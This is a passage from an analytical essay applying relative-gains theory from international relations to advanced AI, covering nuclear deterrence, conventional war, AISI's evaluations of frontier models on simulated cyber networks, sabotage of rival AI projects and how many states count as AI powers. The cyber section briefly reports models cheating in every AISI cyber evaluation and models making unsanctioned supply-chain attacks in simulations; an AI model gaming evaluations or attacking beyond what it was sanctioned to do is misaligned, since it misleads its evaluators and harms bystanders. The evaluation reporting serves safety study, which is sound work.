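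Fearon's result makes the contrast between low and high costs of using force less stark than in Powell's 1991 argument. When force becomes less costly to use, states may still cooperate, but at higher levels of arms. Part of the cost of anarchy is therefore the money states spend on weapons to prevent a partner from using its gains against them, and a count of refused deals leaves out this spending.

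### Grieco's criticism and Powell's reply

In the 1993 exchange published by Grieco and colleagues, Powell answered Grieco's charge that he had ignored other sources of sensitivity to relative gains by discussing the uses of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. He and Snidal both presented their work as part of a context-rich theory that would draw on both realism and neoliberalism. This is a more modest claim than saying that the cost of force explains everything.

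Several items on Grieco's list fit easily into Powell's framework. λ can represent how easily states turn payoffs into capabilities and carry those capabilities into other fields. A long-standing adversary is plausibly a state that wants a different division of what is at stake, or one whose costs of fighting are hard to judge. A state whose relative power has been falling may already have used up the protection that the cost of war gave it, as A had after its first concession.

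Norway's reluctance over Scandinavian trade in the 1950s is harder to explain with Powell's condition. No plausible gain in Swedish industry would have made an attack on Norway worthwhile, so λg was far below c and Norway's k should have been zero. Unless Norway was only protecting its factories, it must have feared some kind of pressure other than force.

The same reasoning can apply to economic pressure. Powell notes that Keohane and Joseph Nye, and separately Stephen Krasner, had suggested that international regimes are more likely to break down when the benefits they provide no longer match the underlying distribution of power, even though the pressure does not come from force. If "attack" means closing a market or cutting off credit, c becomes what the stronger state would lose by doing so. Sweden would have lost far less by closing its market to Norway than by invading, so Norway's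 k may have been above zero after all.

Extending the model like this answers part of Grieco's criticism but could make the theory circular again. Powell's approach improves on an assumed k because an observer can estimate the cost of fighting before a state accepts or refuses a deal. The observer loses that advantage by waiting for a refusal and then looking for a form of pressure whose cost is low enough to explain it. Testing the condition requires specifying in advance what the stronger state might do with its gains and what doing it would cost.

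## Whether advanced AI makes force cheaper

Under Powell's condition, the weaker state stays safe as long as the cost of force, c, is above λg, even if frontier AI widens the gap between the two states or raises the conversion rate. But an invasion, a nuclear strike, a cyberattack and the sabotage of a laboratory have very different costs, and AI may lower the cost of some without affecting the others.

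### Nuclear war

Between nuclear powers, most of c is the damage the victim can do in return. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities. AI could lower c by helping the attacker find those weapons before the attack or intercept them after it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list several AI-enabled "superweapons" that might do this. One is a "transparent ocean", in which sensors reveal every submarine. Others would locate all of a rival's mobile launchers or shoot down its retaliating missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case. To disarm a rival, an attacker has to defeat its early-warning system, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, and intercept whatever survives.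 Pimpale argues that expense has prevented this, not physics, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A leading state might then afford:

- radar satellites, which in some conditions can detect the wake of a moving submarine and can also find mobile launchers;
- laser satellites, which in clear weather can detect submarines down to about 200 metres;
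- underwater drones to follow submarines once the satellites have found them;
- tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit.

Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. A first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might feel less revulsion at ordering one.

This argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the lagging state's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would become cheaper than attack. But Pimpale forecasts a tenfold saving, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to that of the missile.

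Even a tenfold saving looks difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes welding, materials and launch operations. Pimpale also expects parts to become cheaper, since a device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over 100,000 dollars but contain components worth a few thousand.

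Fearon's objection would still apply if hardware were cheap. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for everything from current models to systems far beyond human ability. The term usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He argues that even the most capable of these systems could not give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target. It could run simulations, but would have no good way to tell whether they were accurate.

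A rough calculation, which is not Fearon's, shows how hard the task is. Let s be the chance that at least one weapon survives and reaches a city, and let D be the damage it would do, as a multiple of the value of what is in dispute. If we ignore the other costs of fighting, c equals sD. Suppose the dispute is over a province, and losing a city would be ten times as bad as losing the province, so D is 10. Since no lead matters when c is above 1/2, s must be below 5 per cent for any lead to matter.

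If the victim has 40 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, so s is 0.33 and c is 3.3. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, c drops to 0.39, which is low enough for a very large lead to be usable. But the victim could raise c above 1/2 by adding 12 launchers. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the untested plan has a flaw that lets a weapon through, c cannot fall below 1, however reliable the attacker's missiles are.

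The value of c depends on the stakes as well as the hardware. A government that thought it was fighting for permanent dominance might value that ten times as highly as the province. D would then be 1, and a 33 per cent chance of losing a city would make c only 0.33. Deterrence is therefore weakest when a decisive strategic advantage seems within reach, although a rival with hundreds of warheads would probably destroy more than one city.

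The victim also has many ways to adapt. Fearon mentions the following:

- It can multiply decoys. Edward Geist, whose 2023 book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that combining the sensor data needed to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, and that deception can make the problem arbitrarily harder.
- It can keep its command systems off outside networks, protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes, and program missiles before launch so that nobody can hijack them in flight. Fearon admits that the last measure is dangerous.
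- If oceans become transparent, it can put submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.
- It can use hypersonic missiles, or weapons in partial orbit, that change course unpredictably.
- It can avoid missile defences altogether by hiding small nuclear devices in the attacker's country, much as smugglers bring in drugs.

Satellites and orbital interceptors would do little against smuggled bombs, which Pimpale does not consider among the defender's options. A cyberattack that disabled the victim's command system would probably do so only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

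Fearon uses North Korea to show how far a second strike can protect a weak state. Its population is 7 per cent the size of that of the United States and its economy is tiny, but American superiority has not made it safe to invade or forced its government to stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one, so AI would give its owner limited power to coerce a weaker nuclear state over that state's vital interests.

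AI is therefore unlikely to bring c below Powell's threshold against a state that disperses its weapons and keeps adapting. The threshold is easier to cross when an arsenal is small, kept at known sites or controlled by a government that reacts slowly. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken deterrence given how forces are deployed today, and that restoring it could require a costly and dangerous arms race. Pimpale's argument about costs is more convincing here. A follower might keep its second-strike capability but have to spend more each year to preserve it than the leader spends to threaten it.

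### Conventional war

Nuclear weapons do much less to protect states that lack them, or territory that a nuclear power considers marginal. In these cases, Fearon expects AI to matter in much the same way as earlier military technology. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and also helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance.

AI could reduce the cost of an attack by replacing soldiers with machines and by choosing targets faster and more accurately. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders once more than one state has it, because attackers must cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. New weapons also need factories and trained units, so the defender will usually have some time to respond.

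A large lead in AI could therefore make force worth using against a state without nuclear weapons. Between the United States and China, this is plausible only for limited aims, and only until the lagging side catches up.

### Cyber operations

The evidence is better for cyber operations because researchers can run attacks on simulated networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 computers on four subnetworks, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model being tested starts with access to the network, works alone, and can use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

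In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with the leading American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

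| Model | Results published (2026) | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 |
| Two most capable models tested by then | July | 6 and 7 |

The average number of steps completed across all attempts also rose, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the best American models in the July assessment. Kimi K3 averaged 17. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

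These attacks cost very little to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of one attempt using the full 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, and at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. But c also includes the victim's response and the loss of any secret access that the attack exposes, so it can be far higher than the price of running the software.

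The simulated networks are also easier targets than real ones. They have no active defenders, models are not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers included a route to full control. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and that it planned to build defended networks for future tests. No post title on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 announces results from one. In July AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to treat the success rates as exact.

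Coercing a state through cyberattacks would take much more than a successful break-in. The attacker would need access to many different systems and would have to keep that access until a crisis. It would have to do damage that the victim could not quickly repair, and persuade the victim that giving in would end the attacks. If the attacker showed that it controlled part of a power grid to prove it could carry out its threat, the grid's owner would try to shut it out. Hiding its identity might protect the attacker from retaliation, but a government cannot make concessions to an unknown attacker.

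Force that is cheap but weak makes a state only slightly sensitive to gaps. Suppose λg is the extra share of the stakes that a lead in cyber operations could win, with λ = 0.02, g = 0.2 and c = 0.001. The lead is usable because λg is 0.004, which exceeds c, but the implied k is only 0.02 − 0.001/0.2 = 0.015. A would concede 0.003, so it would still sign a deal that gave it 0.02.

AI might also add to c if its user cannot control whom it attacks. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims through the software or suppliers they rely on. A post in October examined why another model, Mythos 5, had pursued such an attack during an incident at AISI. If a government used agents like these against a rival, they might also attack an ally.

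AI has probably made cyber force cheap enough to use for theft and harassment, though both were already inexpensive. The tests give no similar reason to think cyber force can win major concessions from a well-defended state.

### Sabotage of a rival's AI projects

The state that is behind can also use force by sabotaging the leader's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building vastly superior AI threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Rivals will therefore try to disable the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this will be reluctant to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

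In their account, the saboteur can start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to corrupt training data, tamper with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may not realise it has been sabotaged. The saboteur could then openly attack cooling systems or power plants with cyberweapons, fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

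The leader would find it hard to protect itself. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and push a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

In the earlier example with c at 0.05, A refused a deal worth 0.02 to it because it would later have to concede 0.05 to B. Suppose A can halve B's lead, from 0.2 to 0.1, by sabotage that reduces A's own payoff by 0.01. λg then falls to 0.05, which equals c, so B no longer gains by fighting. A signs the deal because it ends up 0.01 better off. Being able to sabotage B at so small a loss lets A threaten the leader, but it also gives A less to fear from B's lead. If the sabotage fails, A loses the 0.01 and still has to concede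 0.05, so A signs only if the chance of success is at least 80 per cent. B also has less reason to sign, because A may destroy half of the lead that the deal gives B.

Critics doubt that sabotage would be this dependable. Pimpale argues that it works only if the lagging state acts early, because once the lead is large the leader will already have trained its most capable systems. The lagging state would therefore have to act while still unsure how dangerous the project was. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a state can hide its facilities, harden them, or spread copies among its allies. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, since the standoff depends on both sides staying vulnerable, but a state that believes it is winning has a reason to refuse.

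The prospect of retaliation also affects whether force is worthwhile. Mueller notes that an attacker confident of hiding its role is difficult to deter, but that attacks small enough to hide may do little damage. Crippling the whole American AI industry would require much larger attacks, which the country's conventional and nuclear arsenals do much to discourage. But a state that is behind in the AI race might gladly accept losing its own weaker AI industry if the leader lost its industry too. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind.

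China might not want to sabotage American projects. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States build AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Fearon's argument also implies a weaker motive for sabotage, because a state that keeps its second-strike capability has less to fear from another state's lead in AI.

Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent, because it works best when the victim doesn't notice it, while deterrence requires the victim to know what its rivals can do and what would provoke them. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. Yet in August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the American think tank CNAS, still recommended that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to work out at what point and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project.

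So c is probably low enough for espionage and minor sabotage that a lagging state could use them to delay a rival's project. But reliably stopping a well-protected project could require attacks that risk a wider war, and AI has done little to reduce that risk.

### Actual and believed costs

Governments act on what they think force would cost, and they can be wrong. In the example of the province, suppose B's true cost of fighting is 0.12, which makes its lead of 0.2 useless. If B thinks the cost is 0.05, it will fight unless A concedes 0.05, so A is as sensitive to the gap as it would be if the true cost were 0.05. If A refuses, B's mistake also hurts B, but that does not help A when it is deciding whether to concede.

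A's own beliefs matter too. A may refuse a deal because it expects B to underestimate the cost of war, even if B would have judged it correctly. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how fast the technology is really advancing. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Pimpale expects such fears to lead states to enlarge their arsenals and give themselves less time to decide whether to launch, long before anyone builds the satellites and interceptors.

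Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the danger is greatest during a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. But of the two, only transparency directly corrects false beliefs about costs, and Brundage argues that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security.

AI could also make leaders overestimate the cost of force. Fearon observes that a state worried about hidden intrusions cannot be sure its weapons and communications will work. When a system fails in an exercise, the state may not know whether an enemy or an ordinary fault caused the failure. If both sides have these doubts, each has more reason to hesitate before starting a complex operation, even one that would succeed.

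## Snidal's condition on the number of states

Powell's model has only two states, A and B. With more states, A also has to consider its gaps with the others, because a deal that leaves it behind B may put it ahead of everyone else. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) models how much difference the extra states make.

Snidal gives each state a relative weight, r, which is the share of its concern, from 0 to 1, that goes to relative rather than absolute gains. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its only rival's, its utility is

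U = (1 − r)V + r(V − W) = V − rW.

In *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, a Japanese article on repeated negotiation, Ebina (海老名, 2022) likewise restates Snidal's formula as a state's own payoffs minus r times its rival's. Ebina takes r to cover both envy and the threat a rival's gains might pose.

For two states, this is the weighted average that Lieshout proposed in place of Grieco's formula. Here r = k/(1 + k), so k = 1 corresponds to r = 0.5. When r = 1, a state cares only about its lead.

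With N states, each compares its payoff with the average of the other N − 1:

U = V − r × (total payoff of the others)/(N − 1).

A unit gained by one rival lowers the state's payoff by r/(N − 1) instead of r. When r = 0.5, the reduction is 0.5 with two states and 0.1 with six.

### A Stag Hunt with two states and with six

In a Stag Hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. Suppose A and B each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The table gives A's utility at r = 0.5. In the six-state version, the other four states get nothing from the game.

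| Outcome | Absolute payoff | Utility with two states | Utility with six states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defects alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| A cooperates alone | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

With two states, the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. With six it is still a Stag Hunt.

If B cooperates and A defects, A loses 1 unit (3 instead of 4) and B loses 4 (0 instead of 4). Defecting benefits A only if each unit B loses is worth more than a quarter of a unit to A. That worth is r/(N − 1), so the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when r/(N − 1) is above 0.25. With six states this never happens, because r/(N − 1) is only 0.2 even at r = 1.

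Snidal argued that relative gains have much less effect when the original game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ebina reports that the standard two-player games become Prisoner's Dilemmas only when r is high. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector in the Stag Hunt got 2 instead of 3, A would lose 2 units by defecting, and r would have to be above 0.5 even with only two states. A larger number of states doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because each player in a Stag Hunt still defects if it expects the other to.

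Having more states also makes cooperation easier when the original game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated tariff game with equal gains, a state with r at 0.5 needs a discount factor of at least 0.78 if it has one rival. With five rivals it needs only 0.56, which is close to the 0.5 needed by a state that ignores relative gains.

### When a state accepts a lopsided deal

Suppose a deal gives a to one state and b to its partner, and nothing to anyone else. The first state's utility rises by a − rb/(N − 1), so it accepts when

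a > rb/(N − 1).

In the trade agreement worth 10 billion dollars a year to A and 30 billion to B, A refuses at r = 0.5 if there are only two states, because it would need to gain more than 15 billion. With a third state, that threshold falls to 7.5 billion, so A signs. Even if A cared only about its relative position, it would sign in a world of five or more states.

When A refuses a deal, it falls behind the states outside that deal. Suppose six states can each make a deal with every other, and each deal gives both partners 10. If A turns down only B, it stays level with B but falls 10 behind each of the other four. If A turns down everyone, it gets nothing, while the others deal among themselves and gain 40 each. At r = 1, A's utility is then −40, compared with 0 if it had made every deal and stayed level. Even a state that cares only about its relative position would therefore want to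 make the deals.

With more states, B is also more likely to find another partner. With six states and r = 0.5, signing the trade agreement raises A's utility by $7 billion. If A refuses and C signs instead on the same terms, A's utility falls by $4 billion.

### The exchange with Grieco

In the 1993 exchange published by Grieco and colleagues, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his analysis and offered a further proof that relative gains have less effect as the number of states rises, even without the assumptions Grieco objected to.

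Snidal's result is fairly robust to a change in the formula. Averaging a state's leads over all its rivals may seem artificial, since it makes B matter less simply because C exists. Suppose instead that the state adds up its leads and gives the total a weight of r. With six states and r at 0.5, A's utility from a deal with B is 0.5a + 0.5(5a − b), or 3a − 0.5b, so it accepts when a is more than a sixth of b. The threshold is a tenth under Snidal's average, and half when there are only two states. Having more states therefore lowers the threshold less without averaging, but still by a lot, because A's gain improves its position against all five rivals while B's gain hurts it against only one.

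But if A fears that B will attack it, being ahead of C may not reassure it. B's army is just as large when there are four other states in the world. In the illustration of Powell's condition, A still has to concede λg − c to B, unless those states would help A or make B keep part of its army at home to guard against them. Grieco's complaint is strongest here, because Snidal's proof can establish that larger numbers help without showing that a frightened government spreads its concern over all the other states. Grieco himself suggested in 1988 that having more partners might reassure a state, so he and Snidal disagreed less about the direction of the effect than about its importance.

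### Unequal weights and percentage gains

The condition extends easily to a state that worries about some rivals more than others. If w is the share of A's concern about relative gains that falls on B, A accepts a deal with B when a > rwb. In a world of six states, w is 0.2 if A weights its five rivals equally. If only B could threaten A, w is close to 1 and the other four barely affect A's decision. In general, A treats a deal with B as it would in a world of 1 + 1/w equally weighted states, which is six when w is 0.2 and about 2.1 when w is 0.9.

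Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes two other assumptions he considers implicit in earlier work. He argues that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute amounts, and that the number of states now grows mainly because existing ones break up. Under his assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions as the number of states rises.

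A calculation much cruder than a full model shows how this could happen. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of power and can make a deal that adds 2 to A and 6 to B. A accepts if r is below 1/3. B then splits into two states with 50 units each, and A can make a deal half as large with one of them, gaining 1 while its partner gains 3. A now divides its concern about relative gains between two states, so it weights its partner's gain by r/2 instead of r. If A measures gains in units, it accepts if r is below 2/3. If it measures them in percentages, it gains 1 per cent and its partner gains 6 per cent, which A weights as 3r. A therefore still accepts only if r is below 1/3, because the partner's larger percentage gain cancels the effect of the extra state.

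Mosher uses this to make predictions about the breakup of the Soviet Union and the merging of states in the European Union. His point about breakups has little relevance to AI, where a new power would more likely be an existing country that had built up its industry. Percentages seem a better measure than absolute amounts when states are comparable in size, but they can mislead when one is tiny. A country that buys its second warship doubles its navy without alarming other states.

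### Public goods

In Snidal's model, two states cooperate while others stay outside. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, claims that his conclusions are wrong for public goods, which benefit every state whether or not it helped provide them. The summary bases this claim on its author's master's dissertation and gives no derivation, but the basic point is easy to check.

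Suppose A can spend 3 units on a project that gives 4 units to every state, including A. A gains 1 and every other state gains 4. The others' average gain is 4 regardless of how many there are, so A's utility changes by 1 − 4r. At r = 0.5 it falls by 1, so A refuses whether there are two states or sixty. If only A and one partner each received 4 units in a world of six states, A's utility would rise by 0.6.

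A treaty under which all six states contribute doesn't solve the problem. If each state contributes 3 units to such a project, each gains 21. A state that withholds its units gains 20, because it loses the benefit of its own project, while the others gain 17. Withholding is therefore better whenever r is above 1/4, the same threshold as before. Snidal's result applies best to deals whose gains stay with the states that make them. In many real arrangements, which fall between the two cases, members share benefits among themselves and exclude outsiders.

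### Gowa and the two blocs

Gowa (1989), in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade*, argues that a bipolar system has an advantage over a multipolar one in opening markets among states. This is compatible with Snidal's claim that cooperation is hardest between two states, because the difficulty he describes arises between the two great powers, and Gowa's argument depends on alliances.

Gowa's argument begins with the security externalities of trade, her term for trade's effects on a partner's military power. These harm A if the partner is an adversary but help A if it is an ally. In Snidal's formula, an ally would have a negative w, so its gains add to A's utility. Suppose A values each unit an ally gains at 0.1. A deal that gives the ally 30 units then adds 3 to A's security, and A would accept the deal even if A itself lost up to 3 units.

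That bonus depends on the ally remaining an ally. If its gains would count against A by the same amount after it changed sides, a 10 per cent chance of its changing sides reduces the bonus from 3 to 2.4, and a 40 per cent chance reduces it to 0.6. Gowa argues that threats to leave an alliance are less credible in a bipolar system, where an ally has fewer alternative partners. A great power can then let its allies grow rich with less fear of strengthening a future enemy. So the number of great powers can have opposite effects on cooperation within blocs and between them.

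### How many states matter in AI

The number of AI powers depends on the measure. Judged by leading models, there are two, the United States and China. In the British and American institutes' cyber tests of July 2026, China's Kimi K3 came well behind the two best American models, and no third country had a model in the comparison. However, a single set of cyber tests is a narrow measure.

The distribution of AI computing power also suggests a count of two states, though very unequal ones. Data centres in the United States have the most, China comes second, and other countries are far behind. This order is not in much doubt, but exact national totals are unreliable because companies rent chips across borders and disclose little about how many they own.

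Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States has 70 per cent of the total, China has 15, and five other states have 3 each. One standard way to count unequal competitors is to divide 1 by the sum of their squared shares. For these seven states, the result is about 1.9.

If each state worries about the others in proportion to their computing power, the United States accounts for 70/85 of China's concern, or 0.82, and China for only 15/30 of America's, or 0.5. At r = 0.5, China would want at least 41 per cent of the United States' gain from a deal, while the United States would accept 25 per cent of China's. Measuring gains in percentages, as Mosher does, has the opposite effect and gives the leader more to worry about. A deal that added 3 units to each side would increase American computing power by about 4 per cent and China's by 20 per cent.

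The supply of chips involves more states. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. South Korean firms make much of the memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms supply essential materials. By this measure, at least five states matter besides China, which makes its own chips.

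These supplier states affect whether refusing a deal does any good, but they do not dilute America's concern about China as Snidal's extra states would, because they are not rivals for dominance. Suppose A can sell chips to B for a profit of 2, and B gains 30. If A refuses, C may sell them on the same terms. In a world of six equally weighted states with r at 0.5, A should sell if the chance of C doing so is above about 31 per cent. If all of A's concern falls on B, the threshold rises to about 87 per cent. A country with the only supply can refuse without a competitor making the sale instead, at least until the buyer learns to make the product itself.

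### The case for more than two

Allies of the United States do not add to the number of rivals it faces if it regards their gains as harmless or helpful. China's share of American concern then rises from 0.5 toward 1. China, in turn, may count the allies' computing power as American. Gowa's argument suggests that the United States should share chips and models generously with such allies, provided the allies do not pass them on. If an ally's gain of 30 adds 3 to the American payoff and each unit that China gains subtracts 0.475, the benefit disappears once China obtains a little over 6 units through the ally.

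Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a stronger case for counting more states. Some cost so little to run that almost any government could use them for cyberattacks. If the count includes every state that can use AI for theft and harassment, there may be dozens of AI powers. But a state that downloads its models depends on somebody else to release the next one and needs many chips to run them on a large scale, so downloading them does not make it a contender for a decisive strategic advantage.

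An open-weight release is also close to a public good, so the number of states does little to reduce the leader's concern about it. Suppose publishing the world's best model would bring its home country 5 units and every other country 12. At r = 0.5, the leader's utility falls by 1, however many other countries there are. A country with weaker models gives the leader little by publishing them. Suppose that country gains 5, the leader gains 1 and every other country gains 10. If r is still 0.5 and 80 per cent of the publishing country's concern falls on the leader, its utility rises by 3.6. This could help explain why a government that is behind would tolerate open releases, though winning customers from better-known competitors is reason enough for a company to publish.

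Firms also complicate the count. Several American companies compete at the frontier, and each may worry more about the others than about China. A chip seller that cares only about profit will sell to B in both versions of the earlier example, so the government needs export controls to act on its concern about relative gains. Counting states can therefore exaggerate how far each country behaves as a single player. It still seems right to count the United States once when states fear coercion or attack, since its government would decide whether to use force.

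### When nearly all the weight falls on one rival

The two-state case is therefore a good model for most purposes that involve a decisive lead. The next table returns to the Stag Hunt and shows what A chooses as more of its concern falls on B, with r still at 0.5. If B cooperates, A always gets 3 by defecting.

| Share of concern on B (w) | Equivalent number of states | A's utility if both cooperate | A's best reply if B cooperates |
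|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 | 3.6 | cooperate |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3.0 | either |
| 0.80 | 2.25 | 2.4 | defect |
| 0.95 | 2.05 | 2.1 | defect |
| 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 | defect |

At w = 0.95, the result is almost the same as with two states, even if there are 190 others. One state that would defect whatever the other did is enough to prevent cooperation. With the illustrative shares of computing power and r at 0.4, the United States would cooperate if China did, but China would defect in either case. Knowing this, the United States would defect too.

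None of this happens if r is low. In this game, a state with r below 0.25 cooperates with a cooperative rival even if that is its only rival. The small number of AI powers removes one possible check on a concern for relative gains, but it does not create the concern. If the cost of force between the United States and China remains as high as their nuclear arsenals suggest, they have little reason under Powell's model to have a high r.

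Two states with a high r may also reach an agreement slowly. Ebina simulates two governments that negotiate repeatedly over a policy. Each measures its loss by the distance between the outcome and its own ideal, and both start 3.6 units away. The best joint outcome would leave each about 0.7 units away. Before every round, each government picks a negotiator, usually one with more extreme demands than its own, hoping for a better bargain.

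When neither government cares about relative gains, the first round brings both to within 1.2 units of their ideals. When they give relative gains a weight of 0.9, they choose much tougher negotiators, and the first round brings them only to within 2.9 units. The distance falls to 1.1 units after ten rounds and 0.71 after fifty. At a weight of 1, they never move. If one government starts worse off, it picks the tougher negotiator and gains more at first, but it never overtakes the other.

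Ebina concludes that cooperation is possible at any weight below 1, but that governments with a high weight have little incentive to return for another round, because the rival's gains offset much of what they gain from each one. Fifty rounds at two a year would take 25 years. The simulation also leaves out changes in the balance of power between rounds, so neither government has to worry that a concession in one round will weaken its bargaining position in the next.

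## How an advantage turns into power, gradually or suddenly

A concession can weaken a state in later bargaining, an effect that Ebina's simulation leaves out. The size of this effect depends on the conversion rate, λ. The examples of Powell's condition fixed λ at 0.5, but in practice it varies with what the gain consists of and how A can respond. B's chance of victory may also rise slowly for years and then jump.

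### What sets the conversion rate

A gain affects a war only if B spends some of it on its armed forces, or if the gain is itself useful to them. How much a given superiority is then worth depends on the weapons and terrain of the time. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, offers a formula for this last step. A state that holds a share x of all resources wins with probability

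xᵃ/(xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ),

where a measures how strongly the outcome depends on resources. A state with twice its rival's resources wins with probability 0.59 if a is 0.5, 0.67 if a is 1, and 0.89 if a is 3. Fearon calls low values defence dominance, since a small state can still hold out, and high values offence dominance.

A can also build up its own forces. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argues that realists overlook this option. A state is still better off trading if it doesn't have to spend its whole gain on its military. Concern about relative gains should therefore block trade only if the military absorbs a large fraction of the gains or the division is very unequal.

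Suppose B spends 5 per cent of its 30 billion dollar yearly gain from the trade agreement on its army, and A matches this dollar for dollar. A then spends 1.5 billion of its own 10 billion gain and keeps 8.5 billion. More generally, if B spends a share s of its gain W on arms, and A must spend m dollars to offset each of those dollars, A's net gain is V − smW, where V is its gain from the agreement. This is Snidal's formula for two states, with r equal to sm. Here r is 0.05. A would refuse the agreement only if r were above 1/3, which, with dollar-for-dollar matching, would mean B spending more than a third of its gain on arms.

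Morrow's argument works well for ordinary trade, but it assumes that A can buy something that offsets B's gain. If B gains a technique that A cannot copy or counter, m becomes very large, and A may refuse even if B spends little on arms.

Trade can also make rivals arm more if it raises the value of something they both claim. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013) analyze a model in which states dispute a resource such as land, oil or water. At some world prices, free trade leads them to spend so much more on arms that one or both would be better off not trading. For example, if trade brings each state 10 billion dollars but each then spends 12 billion more on its army, both lose 2 billion. Free trade is still always an equilibrium in the model, and sometimes the states' choice resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each opens its markets whatever the other does. Equal gains from trade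 would not solve this problem, because the loss comes from the arms race rather than from one state gaining more than the other.

### Gains that build on one another

Even with a low λ, A can worry about this year's gap if it helps to produce a larger one next year. John Matthews's *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) examines such cumulative relative gains and ties concern about gaps to whether winning now makes it easier to win later.

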